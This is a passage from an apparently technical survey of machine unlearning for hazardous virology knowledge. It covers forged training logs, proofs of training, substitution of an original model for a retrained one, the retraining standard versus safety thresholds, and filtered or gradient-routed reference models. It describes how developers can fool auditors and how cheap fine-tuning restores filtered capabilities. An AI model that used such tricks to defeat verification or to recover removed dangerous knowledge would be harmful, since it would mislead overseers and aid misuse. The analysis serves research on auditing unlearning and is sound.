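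where d is the number of values in an example and r is the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects the gradient. If d − r is 20 and τ is 10⁻⁴, this is 10⁻⁴⁰. A randomly chosen example will practically never work, so they argue that a forger must use strange data, which statistical tests on the listed batches could pick out.

Only a tiny share of possible data would work in a forgery, which is a good argument against finding a match by luck, but forgers search for one. Only a tiny share of possible strings open a given account, too, but that doesn't stop someone who has the password. Thudi and colleagues' attack uses only ordinary training images, so tests for strange data would find nothing. A large text corpus may also contain a preprint or a lightly edited copy of the deleted paper, which would look natural and have nearly the same gradient.

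Checking a complete log means recomputing every step, which Suliman and colleagues note may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data. Storage is also a problem. One checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving one after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes. Spot checks require less computation. If a developer has forged 200 steps and the checker replays a random 1% of the log, there is an 87% chance that the sample includes at least one forged step. If the developer has forged only one, the chance is 1%. The checker must also be able to tell a forged step from a genuine one.

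The checker also has to know whether the log begins from a random starting point, because otherwise the model may have learned the virology papers before the log started. Suliman and colleagues describe another trick, setting the learning rate so low that every step is smaller than the tolerance. Any data will then pass, although a checker who reads the settings should be suspicious.

### Proving the computation

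A more ambitious approach is to make the developer prove each calculation with a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the developer show that it carried out the calculation correctly without revealing private inputs, such as the training data or the weights. The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

Such a proof isn't enough by itself. A developer can run an honest calculation on a forged batch and prove, truthfully, that this batch leads from one checkpoint to the next. Thudi and colleagues make this point themselves and say that there must also be controls on where the data came from. A workable scheme therefore seems to need at least the following:

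- **A commitment to the data.** Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which makes it impossible to change the data later without detection. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach.
- **Batches that the developer can't choose.** *zkUnlearner* (2025) selects them with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random but comes with a proof that nobody tampered with it.
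- **A check for near-copies.** Random selection can still pick an example whose gradient is almost the same as the deleted one's. *zkUnlearner* has the developer prove how similar the updates are and flags suspicious examples.

The last check goes beyond the retraining standard, because an honestly retrained reference model could also have learned from a preprint left in the retain set.

Timing matters as much as the mathematics. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier protocols for certifying properties of models. Most of them either trusted the developer's model or training data, or didn't say when the developer learns which data the audit will use. A dishonest developer who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model that does well on them. (The paper calls this "data forging" too, but it is a different trick from rewriting a log.)

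Assuming the proof works, its implications for removal depend on which procedure the developer ran. If the developer ran ordinary training on the retain set, from a random start and with random batches, the proof shows that the model is a draw from the retrained distribution, which no test of the weights could establish. If the developer ran a certified unlearning procedure, that procedure's ε and δ apply to the model. If the developer ran RMU, the proof shows only that RMU was run, because no theorem connects running RMU with removing anything.

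The amount of computation needed to prove how a model was trained is still a serious obstacle. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* explains that training is harder to prove than a single run of a finished model, because the proof must also cover the gradients, the optimiser's internal records and the random sampling. It names Kaizen as one of the systems making progress. Kaizen's developers reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a 7-billion-parameter language model is 700 times as large. Later systems may well be faster, but there seems to be no published proof covering the full pretraining of a large language model. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target because it involves far fewer steps, but proving it doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining.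 *OVIG* (2026) uses optimistic verification, a family of methods that needs less computation because a claim about training stands unless someone challenges it.

Trusted hardware avoids most of the cryptographic work. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the computer's owner can't tamper with, and then sign a statement of which program ran. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built on Intel's SGX enclaves. It uses SISA, the sharded training method, so each deletion requires only partial retraining. The company first proves that its model learned from a person's data. After a deletion request, it proves that it retrained the affected parts without that data. Proving the original training first keeps the company from inventing a false training history later.

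Weng and colleagues put the enclaves' usable memory at about 94 megabytes in a widely used version and 188 in a newer one, so they had to keep most of the data and models outside and have the enclave check that nobody had altered them. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes, roughly 75 times the newer version's memory. The scheme also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, and it doesn't defend against attacks that steal the enclave's secret keys by observing the hardware from outside.

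### Proving one model and serving another

A company could retrain a model without the virology papers, prove every step, and still mislead its users by answering their questions with the original model. Weng and colleagues call this forking and count it among the main threats, since customers who only see answers can't tell which weights produced them.

When a model's weights are public, the proof can include a fingerprint of the final weights, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it matches. When users can reach the model only through an interface, someone has to connect the proof to each answer. Weng and colleagues run predictions inside the enclave as well, so that a customer can check that an answer came from the retrained model, and they add an auditor to monitor the service afterwards. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*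 (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, using a committed record of the model's internal features to detect whether the model has been swapped during audited sessions.

A cryptographic proof for each answer would be stronger but slow. zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, according to its 2024 paper. That is too slow for a chatbot, but a company could commit to every answer it gives and prove a random sample of them on request. If the company used the wrong model for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time.

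Substituting the original model for the modified one may matter more for hazardous knowledge than for privacy, because the original is often more useful. Biologists who pay for the service would notice if it became worse at virology, so the company has a reason to keep running the original.

### Can a finished model carry its own evidence?

Examiners would not need evidence of how a model was trained if they could confirm removal from the finished model. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a definition that an examiner can check with only the released model and the original data. The examiner compares the model's outputs on the retain set with its outputs on a mixture of the retain and forget sets. The model passes if the examiner can learn almost nothing from the outputs about which of the two the data came from. Xu and Strohmer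 prove that a retrained model would also pass unless it reacted very sharply to small changes in its input.

The definition doesn't need a retrained reference, but it tests something weaker, because a model can treat virology papers like any other text and still know what is in them. Scale may also be a problem. If the forget set makes up a share π of the mixture, the outputs on the two datasets can differ by at most π in total variation distance, whatever the model has learned. For 200 papers among a billion documents, π is 0.0000002, so a test that used the natural proportions would need a threshold below that for any model to fail.

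Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, take the opposite approach and deliberately put a detectable signal into the model. They want a company to be able to show a user that it acted on a deletion request. Their evidence is the gap between the original and unlearned models, averaged over the words of an answer:

gap = average of [ln p_original(word) − ln p_unlearned(word)]

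An auditor can tell the forget set from the retain set if the gap is large for the forget set and near zero for the retain set. Some unlearning methods don't produce this difference, so a training stage called GapWiden adds it. GapWiden raises the average gap on forgotten answers to at least 6, which makes each word about 400 times less probable than before, and keeps the gap on retained answers near zero. In a test on TOFU's invented authors with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GapWiden raised the audit score after gradient ascent from 0.54, which is close to chance, to a perfect 1.00.

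The signal also makes it easier for outsiders to work out what the company deleted. A second stage, GapVeil, is meant to hide the signal. The original model drafts each answer, and the system measures the gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words in that draft, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it returns the draft with the smallest gap.

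A gap between the original and unlearned models can be compatible with retraining-indistinguishability. Retraining would also make the forgotten answers less probable than they were in the original, and the definition limits only what an examiner can learn from the unlearned model without the original. But GapWiden imposes a minimum gap of 6, while retraining would produce whatever gap the data caused. An examiner with the unlearned weights could notice that certain answers were strangely improbable, which is the same sign of excessive forgetting that MUSE's privacy test is designed to detect.

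The paper's subtitle uses "indistinguishable" to describe the text that users see, and even there some difference remains. Tiwary and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recognise answers about forgotten authors because they looked odd. GapWiden raised the attacker's advantage over chance from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent. With GapVeil, the advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven unlearning methods, whereas the result for the retrained reference was not statistically different from chance. The paper's main leakage score is close to perfect because it counts any attack that does worse than chance as a perfect score, even though an attacker could reverse the guesses.

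A more basic objection is that the original model, which learned from the data meant to be deleted, still writes every answer, and the unlearned model only helps to filter them. The system as a whole has deleted nothing. The company computes the audit score itself, and it can get a perfect one by training a second model to assign low probability to certain answers. The score shows that a second model exists and differs from the first on those answers, but not that the company removed the data or stopped using the original model.

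A filter of this kind may be useful to a company that only needs its model to stop giving certain answers. On MUSE's news articles, where the forgotten and retained material overlap heavily, the filter also rejected good answers, so the average score for recalling retained facts fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Hazardous and harmless virology probably overlap at least as much. Tiwary and colleagues also warn against using the method for models with public weights, since someone with the weights might use the built-in gap to extract the data that the company was supposed to delete.

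## Does the retraining standard fit hazardous knowledge?

A genuine record of training without 200 named virology papers would show that those papers did not influence the model. The model could still be harmful, because it could have learned the same methods from other documents.

A retrained reference can be missing because training it costs too much or because nobody has defined it. If the forget set is 200 named papers, the reference is well defined, and the only obstacle is the cost of another training run. If the target is "dangerous virology", someone must first decide which of billions of documents to delete, and different people would delete different ones. Until someone decides, there is no particular model to train, however much computing is available.

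### Which documents belong in the forget set?

Bogen and colleagues accept that some data is dangerous enough in itself to delete, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But many of the relevant documents are dual-use, meaning that they have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, yet deleting all of high school chemistry would remove far more than anyone intended. (A formula is also not enough to make the substance, as they point out.)

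A model retrained without a narrow forget set can still have the capability that unlearning was meant to remove. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because the data includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World. If the forget set is those unlicensed images, CommonCanvas is already a model retrained without them, and by the retraining standard no unlearning method could do better.

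Perhaps the target of removal should be an attribute instead of a list of documents. Xu and Strohmer treat the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as gender. Hazardous knowledge seems more like a column, since many documents contain it to different degrees. Deleting a column isn't enough, though. They cite a recruiting model that favoured men even without explicit mentions of gender, because details such as attendance at a women's college revealed it. Their method limits how much the model's output reveals about the attribute, but it requires data in which the attribute is already labelled, and nobody has a reliable label for how much a paper contributes to a weapon.

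Barez and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, expect developers to need several rounds, adjusting the target as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. In practice, the developer would then choose the forget set by testing what the model can do, and every mistake in that choice would carry over to the retrained reference.

### Dangerous conclusions from permitted facts

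The forget set can be ambiguous even when the target is a single fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that should forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can work out the deleted fact. (The benchmark's family rules make no allowance for stepchildren.) They say that a model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if k no longer follows from what remains:

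k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has lost, R is a list of inference rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

There is often more than one way to meet this condition without removing more than necessary. In the example, the model could forget either who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules. For more than half of the family facts, their search found 6 to 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. The training data gives no reason to prefer one set, but each leaves different facts behind and so implies a different retrained reference.

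They also tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, on four language models. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left enough information for someone to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts as well.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which facts to remove. The method searches a model for chains of facts that support the target, checks that each chain implies the target, and weights each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it. It then removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it makes the forget set depend on the model as well as the data, so two models trained on the same documents could need different forget sets. The search takes about 80 seconds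 per target, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss chains.

Inference is less certain in real subjects than in family trees. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had apparently forgotten that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but had retained the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Those facts make the deleted one likely but not certain, since neighbouring towns can be in different counties. In virology, where nobody has a complete list of rules and many inferences are only probable, someone would have to decide how strong an inference must be for its premises to belong in the forget set.

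### Can models join up scattered information?

This matters only if models, or the people using them, draw such conclusions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer something that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance gave the answer. When asked which city City 50337 was, the model correctly answered Paris. Across the five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time, without the distances in the prompt or any written reasoning.

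In another of their tests, each training example was a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' stated estimates were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could tell from those probabilities which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

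Estimating a coin's bias from many flips illustrates the problem with forget sets. If each document records one flip, each is harmless and reveals almost nothing about the bias, so a filter that judged documents one at a time would keep them all. Deleting half of a large collection would probably still leave enough flips to estimate the bias.

The conditions were favourable, since the model saw about 5,000 examples for each city, all in data made for the purpose. Even so, it failed on some of the more complicated tasks. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they used to compare the two, so that judgement may not hold for later models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to models that use facts from earlier training to make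 sense of later examples.

Recent tests also show that models can do badly when they have to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires two facts. They switched off written reasoning and used only questions for which the model knew every fact separately. Three large open models combined two remembered facts between 37% and 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time.

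*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces some of these failures to the way models learn. The lower layers work out the intermediate answer (the director), but the upper layers have mostly learned to output such facts, not to reason from them. Changing the training so that the model can reuse the same internal steps improved the results substantially, so the weakness is an unreliable safeguard. It also matters less when a model can write out its reasoning, because the model can write down each fact it remembers and work from there.

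### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The models that Detkov and colleagues tested were much better at combining facts when the prompt supplied them. All three combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 4% and 29% with six facts. The prompt used invented names, so the models could not have relied on memory, and it included 16 misleading chains.

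Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *UnUnlearning* that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to control content. Suppose a model understands a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as a big striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can reintroduce it by describing a big striped cat, and the model will again be able to reason about tigers. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

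In their notation, the unlearned model M̂ with a suitable prompt behaves like the original model M on the forbidden material X̂:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because a user can give the retrained model the same prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning needs filters on the model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters also have limits, since whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context.

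*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, but its argument is supported by evidence from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models answered well when the prompt included abstracts.

How much this worries a safety team depends on what the user must already know. Someone who can supply a complete protocol needs a model less. Bogen and colleagues describe two cases in which the user has only part of what they need. The user may have found a recipe but not understand it, and the model explains the difficult parts. Or the user may lack a single harmless-looking detail, such as one chemical reaction, and the model provides it. Removing the recipe from the training data does not prevent the model from helping in either case.

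### Distance and threshold

The retraining standard limits a distance. In the general form that Yoon and colleagues give, with the symbols used earlier for certified removal, it is:

Dist(U(A(D), D, F), A(D∖F)) ≤ τ

Dist measures how far apart the distributions of unlearned and retrained models are, and τ is the largest distance allowed. (ε, δ)-indistinguishability is one way to measure this distance.

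A safety standard limits what an attacker can get. One way to write it is:

help(a, M) ≤ t for every attack a with cost(a) ≤ B

M is the released model together with any filters around it. B is the attacker's budget, which covers money, time, skill and access. The help from an attack is how much closer the attacker gets to causing mass harm than they would without the model. The threshold t is the most help that society, or whoever sets the limit, will tolerate. An attack can include documents pasted into the prompt. If the weights are private, the budget for an attack that needs them must also cover stealing them.

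The retraining standard contains no attacker and no measure of harm. The safety standard contains no forget set and no reference model. It also runs in one direction only, so a model can't fail it by knowing too little. All four combinations of passing and failing are possible:

| | Gives an attacker little help | Gives an attacker dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the retrained reference** | The forget set was the only source of an arbitrary detail | Textbooks teach what the deleted papers taught |
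| **Differs from the reference** | The developer removed all of virology | Brief fine-tuning undoes the suppression |

A model can pass both tests when the hazard is a detail that nobody could infer. Suppose the exact settings that make a difficult procedure work appear only in one leaked laboratory notebook, and the rest of the procedure is useless without them. A model retrained without the notebook is then safe in this respect, and a model certified to be very close to it is nearly always safe too.

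A model can meet the retraining standard perfectly and still be dangerous. Retraining from scratch without the 200 papers makes ε and δ zero, but the new model can still explain the papers' methods if textbooks in the retain set describe them.

A tighter certificate makes this worse because it requires unlearned models to match retrained ones more closely, including in any hazardous knowledge the retrained models still have. Suppose 90% of retrained models would give dangerous help and only 10% are safe. If δ is negligible, at most e^ε × 10% of unlearned models can be safe. At ε = 1, that is 27%, so at least 73% of unlearned models are dangerous. At ε = 0.1, at least 89% are.

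A model can be safe and still fail the retraining standard. If the developer deletes every document about viruses, including textbooks, and trains again, the resulting model can't help with a dangerous virology protocol. But it also fails a first-year virology exam that the model retrained without only the 200 papers would pass, so an examiner could tell the two apart within minutes. The same model would pass the standard if the forget set were every document about viruses, because it is the retrained reference for that set. Whether it passes therefore depends on which documents are in the forget set, even though the danger it poses stays the same.

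In the last case, the developer has released the model's weights and only suppressed its knowledge, so the model fails both tests. If the developer kept the weights private and the suppression withstood prompts, the same model could meet the safety standard, because attackers could no longer fine-tune it.

### Useful skills that faithful unlearning must remove

Training on a forget set can help build skills that extend beyond the examples in it, which Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer's model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to make it unlearn the solutions.

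A model that refuses to answer those particular problems would look successful on most benchmarks while keeping everything it had gained from them. If the original model solves 80% of new problems and the retrained reference solves 65%, a faithful procedure must lower the original's score to about 65%. A math score that stays at 80% after unlearning is evidence of failure, although most papers would count it as preserved usefulness.

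Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. If a company had no right to the data, it has no obvious claim to the skills it built with them. The consequence is harder to defend for hazardous knowledge. The 200 virology papers may have taught the model to interpret genetic sequences, which vaccine researchers need. If the reference lacks that skill, the unlearned model must lose it too. Yoon and colleagues also say that if the reference has a capability, unlearning should not suppress it, even if it is the dangerous one. The retraining standard may therefore require a safety team to remove a useful skill and leave a dangerous one in place.

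It can also be unclear which documents built a skill. Suppose the 200 papers and a set of 200 review articles are each enough to teach the same method. If only one set is removed before retraining, the model still learns the method from the other. Comparing it with the original model suggests that the removed documents contributed nothing, yet removing both sets would remove the skill.

The order of training is a further complication. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning on versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose earlier training followed six different orders. For four of the orders, unlearning made only the target text less probable. For the other two, it also made paraphrases less probable. The same procedure can therefore remove something superficially from one model and more deeply from another, depending on a training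 order that the forget set doesn't record.

The retraining standard fits one kind of safety problem very well. An attacker may slip poisoned examples into the training data so that a certain phrase later triggers bad behaviour. If the developer finds all of those examples, the forget set is exact, and a model trained without them should not have the trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour. A benchmark that checked only whether the model could recite the poisoned examples would have missed the failure.

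### Which requirement suits the purpose?

Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it might still answer the forbidden questions or invent answers to them. They reply that the standard is meant only to ensure that the influence of certain data is removed, and that stopping the model from answering, regardless of what it learned from the remaining data, is a different goal. This is a good defence of the standard for deletion, but they also concede by it that the standard was never meant to measure danger.

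Barez and colleagues reach a similar division from a safety perspective. They see removing specific data as unlearning's most viable use, and call for other approaches to controlling capabilities. They argue, in part, that models may reconstruct removed knowledge, for instance by combining basic programming concepts into a way to attack a computer system. This is mainly an argument, and the experiments on scattered facts support it only in simple settings. They also warn that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them in its own code, a drawback that neither formula measures.

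Bogen and colleagues doubt that any technical method can produce a general-purpose model that does everything except one forbidden thing, because such models are useful for their ability to generalise. They suggest that people often care more about suppressing outputs than about removing data, and that regulators should judge whether a developer made reasonable efforts. A reasonable-efforts test is workable for copyright, where a court can award damages after a mistake, but it is less reassuring for engineered pathogens, where one failure could be irreversible.

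Policymakers concerned with catastrophic misuse have often started from a capability threshold. A US executive order, since rescinded, addressed models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction. An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, rated a model as high risk if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help to create a known type of threat.

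A threshold seems the better requirement for hazardous knowledge, because it describes the harm that people want to prevent and doesn't depend on a list of documents. But it is much harder to specify than the formula suggests. How much an answer helps depends on the user as well as the model, so an answer that is useless to a beginner may give a trained biologist the one fact they lacked. Someone also has to choose t and B, and a lenient choice can let almost any model pass. No finite set of tests can cover "every attack", so a model may seem to pass only because nobody has tried an attack that would work. Comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge can help an examiner judge, and for that purpose the comparison model need not match any exact forget set.

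## What can stand in for a retrained model that nobody has?

A comparison model that merely lacks the hazardous knowledge is easier to specify than an exact retrained reference, but training one at full size costs about as much as training the original. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, at 4 dollars and assumes that training uses about a third of the chip's top speed. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. On those assumptions, repeating one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs (6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens) would cost about 75,000 dollars. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting training runs under the rescinded US executive order, would cost about 330 million dollars in chip time alone.

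One retrained reference model may not be enough, because models retrained with different random seeds can differ a lot on individual questions. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call it "prohibitively costly" to train a separate filtered frontier model for each group of users. An examiner will usually have to use a cheaper substitute.

### A checkpoint from before the data

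Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so an examiner could ask for one saved before the model was trained on the 200 virology papers. That checkpoint has certainly learned nothing from the papers, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. Developers usually shuffle a pretraining corpus, and if the 200 papers are scattered at random through the run, the first one appears, on average, after about 0.5% of the training. A checkpoint from before that point has missed more than 99% of the training, so it is likely to be far weaker than the finished model in every subject.

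Even a late checkpoint is a noticeably worse reference than a nearly exact one. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2, detecting training took over six times as many documents with a checkpoint from before the final training stage as with a nearly exact reference.

A developer who plans ahead can train on the sensitive material last. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on ordinary text and then fine-tuned copies of it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). The base model is then both an early checkpoint of each copy and a model trained on filtered data. At 800 million parameters, the fine-tuned copies had about the same losses as models trained on the specialist text throughout pretraining, so adding that text late did little harm. But the specialist text was only 1% as large as the ordinary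 text, and Roland and colleagues expect that the two approaches might give different results with more of it.

### Smaller filtered models

Another option is to train small models with and without the hazardous text, and see how the gap between them changes with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, took this approach with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small show too little dangerous capability to measure, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

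One study compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering drops every web page that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the page but stops the model from learning to predict the medical words in it. It leaves those words out of the loss and, in one version, also replaces them with a blank marker. The classifier has to read the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. When both filters weakened the model equally in medicine, token filtering weakened it less in biology.

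Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token filtering with blank markers. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model at predicting medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the training compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

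Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, this time with filters that kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They suspect that when a small model gets better at predicting text on a specialist subject, it is mostly learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. As models grow, more of the improvement comes from learning the subject itself. If so, comparing two small models will underestimate how much a large filtered model would lack.

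The size of the effect also varies enormously by subject. When Roland and colleagues filtered one topic out of a collection of children's stories, learning that topic slowed by a factor of only about 1.5, so we can't apply the figure of 7,000 for medicine to virology.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They want tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

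Even a reliable trend would predict only an average, such as the score a large filtered model should get on a set of questions. An examiner could not use it to judge whether one particular answer is suspicious, because a large model might work out a method from textbooks that a small model trained on the same textbooks could not.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Maiwald and colleagues used protein language models to test how much filtering removes and how hard it is to restore what was removed. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by guessing amino acids that are hidden during training. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the team could define what to remove much more exactly than anyone can define "dangerous virology". The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

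Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as it did for medicine. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

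The team restored the ability cheaply by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost 47 to 79 dollars. That excludes the work of finding the sequences, but most of them are public. The team trained each model only once and used a single architecture, so the exact figures may not hold for other runs or architectures.

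A filtered model can still be a good reference even if someone could easily teach it the missing knowledge, because a reference only has to lack that knowledge.

It is also hard to extrapolate how much training a repair needs in larger models, because two studies found opposite trends. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. Some of the disagreement may come from the amount of pretraining each share is measured against, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

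### Models with a removable part

A developer can also arrange training so that the hazardous knowledge collects in one part of the model, then delete that part. This produces two models of nearly the same size from one run. Cloud and colleagues introduced the approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

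1. Reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer for the hazardous subject.
2. Let the whole model read text labelled hazardous, but update only the reserved parameters.
3. Switch the reserved parameters off for text labelled harmless, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Train in the ordinary way on text without a confident label.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

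The method's main advantage over filtering is that it can also remove knowledge learned from hazardous text that the labels miss. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the missed text had got through, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

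They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss, the same as for a strictly filtered model. After RMU, which scrambles activations, it needed 13 million. Their method took about 5% more compute to learn general knowledge.

Roland and colleagues' version, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each subject its own small module. With a module switched off, the model closely matched a filtered model at every size up to 5 billion parameters. One training run supplied five combinations of subjects that took five runs with filtering. The developer can also switch on several modules at once.

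Such a pair of models is attractive to an examiner because the two share the rest of their training. But the model left after deletion is not a retrained reference. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter experiment, about half of the batches of specialist text also updated the shared parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' version, labelled hazardous text never updates the shared parameters directly, but unlabelled text passes through the reserved parameters during training. What the reserved parameters have learned can therefore still influence the shared ones, and no theorem limits this influence. The method also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't supply a reference for a model that already exists.

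### Starting again from a damaged copy

Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, can be used on an existing model. Lee and colleagues had found that a bilingual model kept traces of its Korean after learning to imitate a model without any, but that an imitator starting from random weights did not. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts somewhere in between:

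1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model stops showing the knowledge.
2. Make a copy and damage all of its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one until it works again.

The formula for the damage is:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ_unlearned is the weights after step 1, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The copy is unchanged if α is 0 and starts from scratch if α and β are both 1. Damaging the copy more makes the knowledge harder to bring back, but the copy then needs more training to repair.

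On the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that much compute would still cost about $200–260 million, on top of the cost of the original model.

The results for hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a published model, and tested it on WMDP. The knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but the score on general questions fell by almost 5 percentage points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects the results were weaker because there was too little repair training, which used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

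The damaged copy learns from the unlearned model, so it also picks up that model's mistakes. Distillation worked less well when RMU had already harmed the model's addition and subtraction. A model made this way may relearn about as slowly as a filtered one but may give different answers, so an examiner should check its answers against a smaller, truly filtered model before using them as a reference.

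### More resistant than the reference

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but does nothing else to stop it from learning that subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

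They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss there matched that of an unfiltered model. These are the results at about 1 billion parameters:

| Training method | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
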